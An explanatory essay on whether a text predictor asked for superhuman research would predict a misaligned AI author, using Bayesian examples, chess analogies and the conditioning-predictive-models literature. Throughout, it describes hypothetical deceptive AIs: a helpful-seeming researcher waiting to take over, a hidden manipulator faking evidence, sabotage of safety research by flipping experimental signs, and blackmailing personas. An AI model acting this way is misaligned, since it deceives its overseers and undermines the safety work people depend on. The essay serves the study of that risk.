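# Asking a predictor for superhuman text: the risk of predicting a misaligned AI author

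## Predictors, prompts and the question of who wrote the text

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text, having learned from a very large collection of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as these programs, and their makers then train them further to act as assistants. In 2022 several AI safety researchers began to ask whether a text predictor could produce research beyond human ability if someone gave it the opening of an excellent paper and let it continue. One difficulty is that when a paper is better than people could write, its most probable author may be another AI system, possibly a dangerous one. The predictor will then produce its estimate of what that system would have written.

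### Predicting text means estimating its source

Language models are trained on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training reduces the average loss through a very large number of small adjustments to the model. Researchers call this stage pre-training, and they call a model with no further training a base model. To generate text with a base model, a user supplies an opening, draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the opening and repeats.

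A base model has no personality of its own. *The many masks LLMs wear*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, describes it as a supercharged autocomplete that learns to mimic the author of whatever text it receives. Training has this effect because inferring facts about the author helps the model predict the text. If a letter begins "Dear Granma, thankyou for the", the next word probably names a present. The spelling also suggests a young child, which makes "football" more likely than "casserole dish" and further spelling mistakes more likely. Nobody has labelled the letter with the writer's age, but a model that infers it has a lower training loss than one that does not.

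In symbols, if *a* stands for a possible author together with the author's circumstances, a good prediction has the form

P(next words | text so far) = Σₐ P(*a* | text so far) × P(next words | *a*, text so far).

This is a fair description of what the model computes even if the model doesn't store a list of authors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of speeches by Barack Obama, which a model can continue well only if it has a model of Obama. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that what people write also depends heavily on their surroundings, so a capable model has to represent a good deal of the world as well, probably in more detail near the writer than far away.

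The argument is about predictors in a strict sense. Such a predictor only estimates which text would come next in its data, and it has no goals of its own. It makes each prediction as accurate as it can, and never gives a worse one to make later text easier to predict.

### Conditioning and the camera

Conditioning means fixing some observed text, usually a prompt, and sampling from the predictor's estimate of what would accompany it. The predictor first infers backwards from the text to whatever produced it, then forwards to the continuation. To illustrate the backward step, Hubinger and colleagues note that if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very probably already there yesterday.

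What a predictor infers depends on what else it has learned. In another of the paper's examples, Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model that has also learned that he grew up in the Bay Area might find an earthquake more likely. When ordinary causes explain an observation badly, extraordinary ones become more likely, and this causes much of the trouble with requests for superhuman text.

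Hubinger and colleagues use the word "camera" for the process that turns the world into training data. The image comes from an earlier report by Paul Christiano and others, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which a program predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the lens, a correct prediction of the picture is a wrong description of the vault. For a language model, the camera consists of writing, publishing, crawling the web and filtering the result. The filter can be specific. Microsoft AI (2026) used no text generated by language models in pre-training the base model of MAI-Thinking-1, and tried to remove AI-generated content from the sources it collected. An ideal predictor of that collection would have to account for the filter too.

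A user can therefore condition on what text appears, but never directly on what is true. Hubinger and colleagues call such a condition an observation conditional. A prompt headed "New York Times" establishes only that some document contains those words, and that document could be a parody or a school exercise.

They show the gap with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. They prompted it with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The model denied that any single solution exists, then gave generalities. This is a rather good prediction, because a document with that title written today would probably not contain a solution.

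### The problem

Suppose a user wants the best alignment research possible and writes a prompt that only outstanding work could follow, with a title, detailed praise from experts and a list of open problems that the paper solves. The continuation depends on who would have written such a document. The author could be a brilliant group of humans or an AI system, and the more impressive the described work is, the more likely an AI author becomes. Some of the AI systems that fit the prompt would be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers and users would reject. If the predictor gives most weight to one of those, its output is an estimate of what a misaligned AI would publish as alignment research. That research might well look sound but contain a flaw that serves the AI's own ends, and the user would have no obvious reason to distrust it.

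This risk exists even if the predictor has no goals and is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it with a human who does his best to imitate a malign superintelligence. Taking his advice would be unwise even though he is only human. Models of the time could already predict an AI author, since GPT-3.5 ended one sample essay by crediting it to an AI writer.

### From simulators to conditioning

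Writers on AI safety in the 2010s mostly imagined the kinds of AI that Scott Alexander lists on his blog Astral Codex Ten: agents, which pursue a goal without further human intervention, genies, which follow orders, and oracles, which answer questions. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous janus argued that GPT-style models are none of these and proposed calling them "simulators". Janus compares such a model to a law of physics, which governs both a rock and a person but does not share the person's aims. A language model likewise generates many characters, which janus calls simulacra. Their goals can contradict one another, and a character can disappear when the scene changes.

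From this, janus concluded that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power, and called this the "prediction orthogonality thesis". The thesis implies that a system without goals might simulate either a conscientious researcher or a hostile AI.

*Simulators* appeared in September 2022, but its ideas were already circulating, and researchers around Evan Hubinger were working out how one might use such a model. Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, took up a question from Hubinger. If a prompt describes Alice, the world's best alignment researcher, and the resulting text does well on every test, who is Alice? Jermyn distinguished an Aligned Alice, who is helpful, from a Deceptive Alice, who acts helpful until she can take over, and a Confused Alice, an overconfident human who passed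 the tests by chance.

Confused Alice is the easiest to exclude. Jermyn's prompt adds the observation that Alice has solved 47 open problems and that three proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed the results. But a deceptive AI could solve the problems just as well as an aligned one, so this evidence doesn't distinguish between the other two. Jermyn also noticed that an Alice who had taken over the world could have manipulated the checkers. For Deceptive Alice he suggested "honeypots", scenarios in which a misaligned AI would gain by revealing its misalignment, but conceded that these would miss an AI committed to very subtle sabotage.

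His alternative was to simulate patient humans instead of AI authors. In one prompt, humanity bans machine learning capabilities research in the year 2000, spends 2% of its output on alignment and produces a textbook in the year 4000. A commenter worried that this world is so unlike ours that a model might assign more probability to a deceptive AI having already taken over and staging the whole history. This objection is serious because the condition meant to exclude AI could itself become evidence of its presence.

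Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, was more hopeful about what the method could avoid. He argued that conditioning selects outcomes by how likely they are, regardless of how well they serve a goal. Asking for a lot of paperclips produces a story about someone buying paperclips in a shop, where a powerful optimiser might have turned everything into paperclips. This seems right for modest requests but is much less reassuring for extreme ones, since the most likely route to an extreme outcome may itself involve a powerful AI. Jose did list deceptive simulated researchers among the problems to solve.

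By September 2022, Lucassen and Hubinger described this as the central puzzle of the project in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. Getting research much better than the world is on course to produce requires asking for unlikely scenarios, but a scenario that is too unlikely suggests that an AI is arranging it. They therefore accepted improbability sparingly, and only where it reduced some larger risk.

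In a long paper of January 2023, Hubinger, Adam Jermyn, Johannes Treutlein, Rubi Hudson and Kate Woolverton brought these threads together. They hoped to get research help, at human level and slightly above it, from a system without goals. A user could condition the model on a researcher starting a project, then ask for an observation of the results a year later, and so get the product of a year's thought without the wait. The predicted researchers were to be human, working in a world without advanced AI. Hubinger and his colleagues also thought that because prediction is such a simple objective, it would be easier to instil reliably than the objectives of other AI designs. They concluded that conditioning was the safest known way to draw such abilities out of language models, provided that users could keep the models from predicting other AIs.

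The plan did not catch on. In *The Case for Predictive Models*, Hudson (2024) recalled that reactions were mostly positive but there was little discussion, and that even the people who proposed the plan had largely moved to other work. A critic in the comments thought it very hard to know which condition a prompt imposes. The critic added that the method would probably need larger models than ordinary training to be equally useful, and that larger models are riskier. Another commenter replied to the post that a predictor predicting a deceptive AI still looked like a huge problem. One can think that conditioning is a poor way to get alignment research and still worry about what a predictor will do when asked for superhuman text.

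### Which models the argument covers

The argument concerns predictors, and a given language model may not be one. Hubinger and colleagues assume as a working hypothesis that language models are predictors, but they list other possibilities, including a loose collection of heuristics and a deceptive agent that only pretends to predict. The models people use today have also had much more training after the base model stage, on dialogues in which developers reward the answers they prefer. Hubinger and colleagues thought many such models might still behave as predictors, but they were unsure about those trained on human ratings.

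Marks and colleagues, writing at Anthropic three years later, describe a range of views. At one end, the trained model remains a neutral simulation engine, and all goals belong to the assistant character it simulates. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. They also consider a stronger version of the predictor hypothesis, in which further training is itself a form of conditioning. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character is speaking, and the model then predicts that character. They judge this version somewhat too strong.

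Marks and colleagues describe mixed evidence. Outside the usual chat format, trained assistants mostly continue text as base models do. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as a fragment of a programming notebook. But the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a task the model prefers and one it strongly dislikes. The model wrote heads, the preferred outcome, 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the assistant model clearly favoured the preferred task, while its base model typically stayed near even odds. Predicting what the user would write gives no basis for favouring either task, so on this test at least, the further training has added something beyond that prediction.

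Modern AI is still built on prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, describes its other methods as mostly ways of harnessing a predictor trained on a very large dataset. That predictor is also improving quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used figures OpenAI published for 13 of its base models to calculate that the average loss per token fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. The test text was OpenAI's own code, so it is hard to tell from these figures how much better the models have become at working out who wrote an essay or a research paper.

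## How a demand for quality shifts the odds towards an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to explain the effect of asking for quality. In 1990, the players of an exceptionally strong game were most likely exceptional humans. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer.

Between those dates, computers overtook people at chess. In 1988 the computer Deep Thought became the first to beat a grandmaster in a regular tournament game, but a year later Garry Kasparov easily won both games of a match against it. In 2006 a program on ordinary desktop hardware beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, lists ratings from 2023, when Magnus Carlsen was the only human above 2800 and the program Stockfish 16 was at 3544. On chess's Elo scale, a 200-point lead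 means an expected score of about 75%, counting a draw as half a win, and a 700-point lead means about 98%. The gap is enormous, though the comparison is rough because computers and people mostly play in separate pools.

Unusually strong chess play was therefore evidence of a human champion in 1990 but of a machine by 2022. The worry about superhuman text is that high quality in research and other writing will likewise become evidence of an AI author.

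### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in the form of odds:

P(AI | text) / P(human | text) = (P(AI) / P(human)) × (P(text | AI) / P(text | human)).

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which measure how common AI authors are relative to human ones among texts of the relevant kind. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely an AI author is than a human one to produce this text. Hubinger and colleagues expect both to grow, because more AI writing on the internet raises the prior odds and better AI raises the likelihood ratio for good text.

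An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose AI systems wrote 24% of all texts, so the prior odds that a text has an AI author are 0.24 / 0.76, or about 0.32. Suppose also that human texts have quality scores that follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that AI scores follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 0.5. With this small advantage, a random AI text scores higher than a random human text 64% of the time.

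When a prompt requires a score above 3, about 1 human text in 741 qualifies, compared with about 1 AI text in 161, so the likelihood ratio is 4.6. Multiplying this by the prior odds gives odds of 1.45, or a 59% probability of an AI author. The probability is 30% if the prompt requires only a score above 0, and 79% if it requires a score above 5. The ratio grows with the required score because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly. Half a point makes little difference near the middle, but AI texts are about twelve times as likely as human texts to score above 5.

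These results depend heavily on the assumed curves. The table keeps the human scores and the 24% share and varies only the AI scores.

| AI scores | AI author if score above 0 | above 3 | above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 30% | 59% | 79% |
| Mean −0.5, standard deviation 1 | 16% | 5% | 2% |
| Mean −0.5, standard deviation 1.5 | 19% | 70% | 99% |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.8 | 32% | 17% | 1% |

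If AI writing is worse than human writing on average and equally varied, a demand for quality makes a human author more likely. But at high scores the spread in quality matters more than the average, so comparing average AI and human writing is a poor guide to who produces the very best work. AI authors still write most of the top-scoring text if their work is worse on average but more varied, and almost none of it if their work is better on average but more uniform.

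*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) offers some evidence on literary prose from an experiment that compared professionally trained writers with language models imitating critically acclaimed authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human texts when the models worked only from a prompt, but preferred the AI texts after the models had further training on the authors' complete works. Lay readers preferred the AI writing too. A request for literary excellence could thus favour a human or an AI author, depending on which AI systems the predictor expects to find in its data and whose taste the prompt describes.

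The quantities in the formula are the predictor's own estimates. If a model's training data end in 2021, most of the AI writing in them is poor, so the model would treat excellent writing as a sign of a human author unless the prompt also implied a later date.

### If human ability has a limit

Bell curves have no upper end, so in the example there is always some chance that the author is human. But real human ability probably does have a limit for a given task and amount of time. If no human text can score above 4, the probability of an AI author rises only from 59% to 60% for a prompt that requires a score above 3, but it is 87% for a score above 3.9 and 100% for a score above 4. This last figure doesn't depend on the prior, so it would be 100% even if AI systems had written only one text in a million.

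Hubinger and colleagues accept this consequence. They hope that careful prompts can keep the model predicting human authors for work up to the best that any conceivable group of people could produce, but they think that asking for anything fully beyond that level essentially guarantees an AI author. A real predictor would never be quite certain where the limit lies, so it would leave some probability for an unknown genius, a hoax or a mistaken judgement of quality. These possibilities make an AI author slightly less certain, though a hoax would not give users the research they want.

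A predictor that puts 59% on an AI author draws one word at a time, and each word becomes evidence about who is writing the next. Its continuation will therefore tend to settle on one sort of author rather than blend human and AI writing. The GPT-3.5 essay that ended by crediting an AI writer may be an example. When Hubinger and colleagues instead placed the byline above the essay, the model filled in "Sophia". The text of its own essay may have led the model to assign a higher probability to an AI author, or the model may merely have learned that a byline so late in an article usually belongs to an AI. This version of GPT-3.5 had also been trained as an assistant, which may have made it more likely to mention AI, so the example is only suggestive.

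### An AI that can fake the evidence

The AI authors discussed so far simply write and publish texts of varying quality. The conditioning project's strategy post of September 2022 considered a much more extreme case. In the predicted world, an AI has secretly gained control and arranges events so that whatever the prompt describes comes true. It does this because it expects people in other worlds, where it has no power, to run predictors and act on the output. It can influence those people by controlling what the predicted researchers publish.

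Not every misaligned AI would bother, but Hubinger and colleagues reply that it is enough for some to care, provided the predictor takes this into account. They also expect readers to find the story far-fetched, but a full solution to alignment within a year is also very improbable, so a predictor that has to account for such a solution must compare two improbable histories.

Let *m* be the probability that the predictor assigns to a hidden manipulator before it sees the prompt. Let *x* be the natural probability of the prompt's condition, meaning the probability that it would come about without any manipulation. The strategy post assumes that the manipulator can anticipate any condition and satisfy it with near certainty. The likelihood ratio is then 1/*x*, and the probability of manipulation after the prompt is

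*m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*x*).

With *m* at one in a thousand, a condition with a natural probability of 0.1 gives about a 1% chance of manipulation. A condition with a natural probability of 0.001 gives 50%, and one of 0.00001 gives 99%. In the quality example, the likelihood ratio reached only twelve. Here, the ratio in favour of a manipulator rises without limit as the condition's natural probability falls.

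Chess has a real counterpart to this calculation. Time reports that Regan's program detects cheating by working out the odds that a player of a given skill could find a given set of moves. His slides, *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, discuss a performance that a fair player would match or exceed about once in 30,000 times. At an in-person tournament, where perhaps one player in 10,000 cheats, the odds that this player cheated are only 3 to 1, which Regan considers insufficient. He estimates that between one in 100 and one in 50 players cheat online, and at the lower rate the same performance gives odds of about 300 to 1. These odds assume that a cheat is certain to perform that well, which is the same simplification as assuming that the manipulator can satisfy any condition.

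The conclusion is no more reliable than the prior. *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 players with one cheat, and a test that flags him along with ten honest players. A flagged player then has a one in eleven chance of being guilty. But if nobody cheats, every flagged player is innocent, and the test results would look nearly the same. Chess officials can estimate the rate of cheating from known cases, whereas there is no such record of AIs secretly taking over the world.

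### The floor under safe requests

The formula implies a limit on how improbable a request can be before a manipulator becomes the more likely explanation. That limit, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as a floor, is where *x* equals *m* and the chance of manipulation is about one half.

A 50% risk is very high, so a careful user would stop well above the floor. To keep the chance of manipulation below some level *r*, the condition's natural probability must be at least *m*(1 − *r*) / ((1 − *m*)*r*). If *m* is one in a thousand and *r* is 1%, this minimum is about 0.1, so the user can ask only for things that were at least that likely to happen anyway. No request of this kind can bring the risk below *m*.

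Asking less specifically makes a prompt somewhat less improbable. Suppose that each of 1,000 research groups has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem. A prompt in which one particular group solves it has a natural probability of 0.0001, and with the same *m* the chance of manipulation is 91%. If the prompt lets any of the groups solve it, the natural probability rises to about 0.095 and the chance of manipulation falls to 1%. The strategy post therefore recommends the broadest condition that still serves the purpose. Regan allows for a related effect in chess when he asks how many other players one could have tested, since a rare performance will turn up somewhere if enough people play.

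One way to try to get around the floor is to describe a world in which nobody can build a dangerous AI. Hubinger and colleagues list several events that would slow AI development, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, an "AI winter", or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. Describing such an event can lower the risk. Suppose the predictor assigns a 10% chance to a dangerous AI arising over the next ten years, in addition to the one in a thousand chance that one already exists. A prompt that asks for research from ten years ahead would then carry a risk of about 10%. If the prompt also includes news reports of a disaster that has a natural probability of 2% and would cut the chance of a new AI to one in a thousand, the total risk falls to about 5%.

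Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from an AI that may already exist. A disaster next year cannot affect whether someone built a superintelligence last year, and such an AI could fake reports of the disaster. Since the user can only condition on reports, the odds of an existing manipulator rise by a factor of 50, from one in a thousand to about one in twenty. If the disaster's natural probability were only 0.05%, the chance of manipulation would be 67%, far worse than if the user had not conditioned on a disaster. Shortening the period to one year doesn't solve the problem either. It leaves less time for a new AI to appear, but makes it harder to explain how humans did the research so quickly.

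The probabilities that matter are again the predictor's, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that these may differ from the user's. A user who thinks nuclear war is fairly likely might choose it as a mild condition, while a predictor that understands international politics better considers it almost impossible. The researchers also suspect that *m* could be quite high by the time predictors this capable exist, if only because nobody can be sure what other laboratories have built.

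### Why a weak predictor is enough

A predictor can attribute text to a malign superintelligent AI without being superhuman itself or having an example of such an AI in its training data. Its model of the world only needs to include the possibility that such AIs exist and do dangerous things, which people already understand. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predictors should start predicting a malign superintelligence before one exists, since a surprising prompt raises the probability they assign to one already being at work.

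The imitation would be imperfect, and how much this matters depends on the predictor's ability. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger says that even a "really dumb model" can try to output what it thinks a superintelligent AI would do, but will be very bad at it. A commenter expected a predicted superintelligence to be incoherent and to sound cleverer than it was, since no training document comes from a real one. Hubinger agreed that getting a literal prediction of a superintelligence would take a lot of optimisation, but he expects developers to apply a lot.

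The commenter is probably right about weak models. A request for superhuman research is likely to produce confident nonsense, which does little harm if people check it. A predictor about as capable as a good human researcher is more dangerous. It cannot reproduce a superintelligence's deception, but it can attempt deception competently, and a competent researcher who wants to plant a flaw in a paper may well succeed. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hundreds of humans, all trying their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, could be an existential risk. Someone could easily run a predictor hundreds of times.

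The predictor's limits cap what the user can gain. In the quality example, suppose the model's best work scores 3. A prompt that requires 5 will not raise the quality above 3, but it will raise the probability of an AI author from 59% to 79%. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that an exaggerated request will often draw out the best the model can do, but so would a request that matches the model's ability, with a smaller chance that the model imitates an AI.

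### A boast is weak evidence of quality

All the calculations on quality treated the quality of the text as given. When the predictor starts to write, it usually has only a prompt. A prompt that praises a paper does not guarantee that the paper is excellent, because people also praise bad papers, and such praise can appear in parodies and science fiction.

Suppose every text scoring above 5 receives the praise in the prompt, but so does one in a thousand of the other texts, whether by humans or by AI. The praise then gives almost no information about the author, because texts above 5 are far rarer than one in a thousand. The likelihood ratio drops from about 12 to 1.003, and the probability of an AI author stays at 24%. However, the user will probably receive an ordinary text.

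In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023), Nardo makes a similar point about prompts that flatter the character answering the user's questions. Describing the character as smart and honest can improve the answers, because such characters answer correctly more often on the internet. But giving the character an IQ of 9000 and an unlimited computer makes the answers worse. Nobody truthful describes a person that way, so the text is probably fiction, and supposed geniuses in bad fiction make stupid mistakes. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, because that sentence is part of the same text and no more trustworthy than the rest.

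This is a serious weakness in the simple form of the argument, and it fits GPT-3.5's behaviour when a prompt promised a full alignment solution and the model wrote generalities. But it gives little reassurance to a user who wants real quality, because a prompt that better establishes the work's excellence also makes an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues propose to exclude fiction and parody with more observations: the paper is online on several different days, it did not first appear on 1 April, other sources analyse it in technical detail, and researchers sign their endorsements cryptographically. If such evidence cuts the rate of false praise from one in a thousand to one in ten million, the probability of an AI author in the example rises from 24% to 74%.

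A prompt can include good work as well as praise for it. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn considers a prompt that opens with 132 theorems and their proofs, which demonstrate mathematical ability instead of just describing it. But the user can include only proofs that somebody has already found, and if humans found them all, those proofs can't show that the author is much better than the best humans. For harder problems, Jermyn has to rely on reports that others have checked the solutions, which a manipulator could fake. He suggests asking the predicted author for some of the proofs and checking them in the real world. This would expose a fraud, but it would not rule out an AI author that can supply correct proofs.

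### Whether a manipulator could satisfy any condition

The floor depends on the assumption that a manipulator can make any condition come true. If it succeeds only with probability *s*, the likelihood ratio is *s*/*x* and the floor falls from *m* to about *s* times *m*. If *m* is 0.001 and *s* is 0.01, a condition with a natural probability of 0.001 carries a risk of about 1% instead of 50%. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the floor would fall in this way.

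A comment under the strategy post proposed lowering *s* on purpose by preparing ten equally useful conditions and choosing one at random, so that a manipulator could guess the right one at most a tenth of the time. A reply showed why this gains nothing in simple cases. The conditions must be mutually exclusive, or the manipulator could satisfy them all. If there are four such conditions, each with a natural probability of one in eight, the manipulator guesses correctly a quarter of the time, so the likelihood ratio is two. The user could get the same ratio without the random choice by conditioning on the more likely event that any one of the four happens, which has a natural probability of one half.

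Much depends on whether *s* stays high as *x* falls. It probably does for reports, since an AI that controls what people publish can fake news of a spectacular result as easily as news of a modest one. For results that anyone can check, the AI's real ability limits *s*. For example, an AI cannot supply the factors of a very large number unless it can find them. Hubinger and colleagues also mention the outcome of a truly random number generator, which no AI could influence. But the user conditions only on a report of the outcome, and the predictor might suppose that an AI had hacked the generator.

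The prompt may also surprise the predictor less than one would expect. Given outstanding alignment research dated today, it might infer a world where the whole field is further along, which Hubinger and colleagues note would limit how strange its predictions become. Comments on *Conditioning Generative Models* dispute the same point. The commenter who suspected a deceptive AI behind Jermyn's strange world reasoned that if a future is very unlikely to follow from the present world, more of its probability will tend to come from other pasts, many of them dangerous. Someone replied that the model's expectations come from a vast amount of real text, and asked why an AI staging events should be more likely than humans doing something odd. The reply seems right for mildly odd conditions, because people have often done odd things.

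Another commenter doubted that a model would simulate worlds at all. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and a language model might likewise go straight from a prompt to a plausible text. The frequency of AI authors in its data would still affect the text, but the model might never simulate an elaborate history with a hidden manipulator.

Training does little to determine a model's value of *m*. Suppose there is no hidden manipulator, and one predictor gives a manipulator a probability of one in a thousand while an otherwise identical predictor rules it out. Over the entire training collection, the first predictor's total loss is higher by at most about 0.001. A model's success at predicting ordinary text is therefore almost no evidence about its value of *m*.

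## How likely the predicted AI author is to be misaligned

An AI author is dangerous only if it is misaligned. If the predictor expects the AI systems that could write superhuman research to be honest and careful, its estimate of their work may be just what the user wants. The probability to worry about is therefore a product:

P(misaligned AI author | text) = P(AI author | text) × P(misaligned | AI author, text).

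Asking for higher quality raises the probability that the predicted author is an AI. In the invented example, requiring a score above 3 made that probability 59%. If the predictor assigns a 10% chance that such an AI is misaligned, the probability of a misaligned AI author is about 6%, and if it assigns a 90% chance, the probability is about 53%.

### Safe only if AI was going to be safe anyway

Suppose a user asks for a full solution to the alignment problem, published a year from now, and the predictor attributes it to an AI. To continue the document, the predictor has to estimate what kind of AI people will have built by then. If its data suggest that developers will fail at alignment, the predicted author will probably be misaligned.

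Hubinger and colleagues conclude from this that predicting a future with AI in it is probably safe if misaligned AIs were unlikely to appear anyway, and highly unsafe if they were likely to appear. Without some further precaution, conditioning would work only where AI was already going to turn out well, so it would not lower the overall risk of an AI catastrophe.

This seems roughly right, but it treats the predicted author as a typical AI of its time, and aligned and misaligned AIs may differ in how likely they are to publish this particular document. Suppose the predictor expects half of all advanced AIs to be misaligned. If an aligned AI is four times as likely to publish an alignment solution, the chance of a misaligned author falls from 50% to 20%. But a convincing fake may be much easier to produce than a real solution. If a misaligned AI is ten times as likely to publish something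 that fits the prompt, the chance rises from 50% to 91%. This second case is more plausible if alignment is hard, because an aligned AI can publish a real solution only if it finds one.

Informed people disagree widely about how likely misaligned AI is. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If recent events similarly lowered the probability a predictor assigns to misaligned AI, it would presumably predict a more benign AI author. However, the user can't easily find out whether they did, and a user who shares Dalrymple's optimism has less need of a superhuman alignment paper.

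Hubinger and colleagues point out that real progress also makes the method somewhat safer, because the more researchers learn now about using predictors safely, the more likely a predictor is to predict that they will succeed.

### How text alone can do harm

A predicted author can affect the world only through what readers do with its text. The main example in the 2023 paper is a flawed alignment solution. A user asks for a way to train AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The predicted author supplies a method that passes the tests a reader would think of but produces an AI that pursues other goals. Developers then use the method to train a powerful system, which, unlike the predictor, has goals and can act on them.

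The flaw could be very small. In the discussion under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger wrote that his main worry is the sabotage of AI safety research. He argued that a misaligned model doesn't need to be able to take over the world if people use it to design its successor, because it can align the successor to itself and leave the takeover to that more intelligent system. He added that sabotage might only require flipping the sign on some experiments. He was writing about AI systems that work as researchers, but a predicted paper could have the same effect. If it reports that a harmful safety measure helped, developers may adopt that measure.

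Checking is the obvious defence, and repeating the experiment would expose a flipped sign. Hubinger and colleagues considered a much stricter version, in which users accept only proofs that a computer can check. They thought this was unlikely to work, because people don't know how to verify most of what they want from a powerful AI this way, and because the verification process could itself have weaknesses. Even a correct proof only shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, so a malign author could put the flaw in the assumptions about how real AI systems behave.

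They therefore plan as if looking at a predicted malign superintelligence's output were always fatal. This rule makes sense for extremely capable predictors but is too strong for one with roughly human skill.

### Four AI characters

In his November 2025 post, Hubinger returned to the argument that more capable models will predict different AIs. He asks the reader to imagine a model with only four personas, meaning characters that it can play:

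- an aligned AI below human level, with traits from fiction about AI
- a misaligned AI below human level, with traits from fiction about AI
- an aligned superintelligence, with traits from the model's guess about how real superintelligent AIs might behave
- a misaligned superintelligence, with traits from the same kind of guess.

Developers then train the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so the two superintelligent personas score poorly and training favours the other two. As the underlying predictor improves, it imitates a superintelligence better. Playing an AI of less than human ability then limits the model's scores, and training starts to favour the superintelligent personas.

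In this example, training selects the persona. A prompt for superhuman work similarly affects which author a plain predictor predicts, because that author must be able to do the work.

Hubinger considers the misaligned superintelligence much harder to deal with than the misaligned AI from fiction. The misaligned personas that researchers have found so far are easy to catch. They write their bad reasoning where people can read it, and they do melodramatic things such as blackmail, which he thinks clearly come from something close to the fictional persona. A persona based on a serious guess about superintelligence could be much better at hiding its aims. The melodrama worries him because he thinks it suggests that nobody has yet pushed models very far towards highly capable personas. He also told a commenter that real personas probably lie on a continuum and that the four personas are only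 an illustration.

A more demanding request makes a superintelligent AI author more likely, but that alone does not make a misaligned one more likely. Suppose a predictor expects 99% of AI texts to come from ordinary systems, 5% of which are misaligned, and 1% to come from superintelligent systems, half of which are misaligned. If both kinds of system can meet a request, the chance that an AI author is misaligned is about 5%. If superintelligent systems can always meet it but ordinary ones succeed only once in 10,000 attempts, nearly all the AI authors are superintelligent and the chance rises to about 50%. But if only 1% of the superintelligent systems are misaligned, the same demanding request lowers the chance from about 5% to about 1%.

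So the argument also needs the premise that models predict superintelligent AI will be worse than ordinary AI. Hubinger seems to accept this. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports his remark that the problem may become far worse once models see themselves as superhuman AIs, because what they learn about such AIs in pre-training appears far more negative. This is plausible, since so much writing about superintelligence warns against it. But a very good predictor would also weigh how good the arguments in those warnings are and how alignment research is going, so its estimate of the risk might be higher or lower than that of the people who wrote them.

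The November 2025 post also contains a more reassuring estimate, but for a different danger. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that scaling up pre-training would by itself produce misaligned models, with catastrophic results, at 5–10%. He has since lowered this to 1–5%, because much larger models have continued to behave like predictors and have not become agents with goals of their own. The worry about predicted authors applies fully even to a perfect predictor, so evidence that models remain predictors doesn't reduce it. In 2024 he also gave a 10–15% chance of catastrophe from reinforcement learning that selects misaligned personas, and a 20–25% chance from training on long tasks that reward gaining power and resources. None of these figures is an estimate of how often a request for superhuman text would lead to a misaligned author.

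One reader of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* wrote that even if pre-training yields only a predictor, many users would immediately ask it to predict what an intelligent agent would do to achieve some goal, and all the standard worries would apply again.

### Whether a predictor needs a real example

Someone replied that this would not work for a superintelligent agent. The user would need a prompt whose continuation in the training data was written by a superintelligence, and no such documents exist. The model would instead write something like *Understand*, Ted Chiang's short story about a man whose intelligence grows far beyond the human range.

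Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the AI safety researcher who expected a predicted superintelligence to be incoherent, similarly argued that misaligned personas come from the pre-training data and are therefore at human level. He thinks they will probably misbehave in ways that people can verify, even if the stakes rise as models do more.

Hubinger and colleagues had already answered that a predictor needs only the idea that such an AI could exist, not a real example. Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether the predictor will attribute a text to a misaligned superintelligence, and the second is how well it can then write as one. Garriga-Alonso has a strong argument on the second, because a model can't copy skills that neither its data nor its own reasoning contain. Hubinger and colleagues have the better argument on the first, since novelists write about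 superintelligent machines without having met one. Chiang's story, for example, is a human guess at a superhuman mind.

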